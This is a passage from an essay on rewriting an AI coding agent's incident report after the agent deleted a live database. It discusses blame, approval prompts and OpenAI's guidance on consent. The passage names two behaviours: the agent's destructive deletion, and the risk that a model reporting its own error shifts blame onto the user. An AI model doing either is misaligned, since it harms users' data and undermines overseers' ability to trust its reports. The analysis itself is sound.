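The most debatable change is removing the apology. People like apologies, and a single "Sorry" at the start would fit OpenAI's rule and do little harm. The apology becomes a problem if it replaces the facts, or if a company takes the user's satisfaction with it as evidence that someone has dealt with the error.

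The new report is also about ten times as long as the apology. An engineer in an emergency may not finish it, so the deletion comes first. A shorter version could keep the first sentence, the doubt about the backup and the two commands to check, and put the rest behind a link. This would follow OpenAI's advice to give the main points first.

### Naming the approval fairly

The sentence about the engineer's approval is the most likely to be unfair. When the mock jurors couldn't leave an AI's share of the blame with the AI, they often moved it to the user. A report that mentions the user's approval but not the company's choices could encourage readers to do the same.

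OpenAI's rules show why clicking to approve a command doesn't prove that the engineer knew what it would do. The company warns that too many confirmation requests can get users into the habit of approving everything. It also wants a model that asks to send sensitive information to explain what it will send and to whom, so that the user can give informed consent. By the same standard, a request to delete data should show which data and which database, because otherwise the engineer has agreed to something other than what happened.

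The rewritten report therefore describes both the prompt and the approval. If the prompt had displayed the live address in large letters, the report should include that, even though it would count against the engineer. Leaving out the approval would protect the engineer but hide a weakness in the process, and the next engineer might click through the same prompt.

Fair wording is hard to guarantee when the model writes the report, because it is describing its own error and its developer benefits if readers blame the user. The coding tool could supply this part of the report instead. OpenAI already recommends recording what a user has authorised, including the tools the agent may use and the most it may spend, in a structured form that others can audit. A tool that kept such a record could attach the exact prompt the engineer saw, the time of the click and the name of whoever set up the account.
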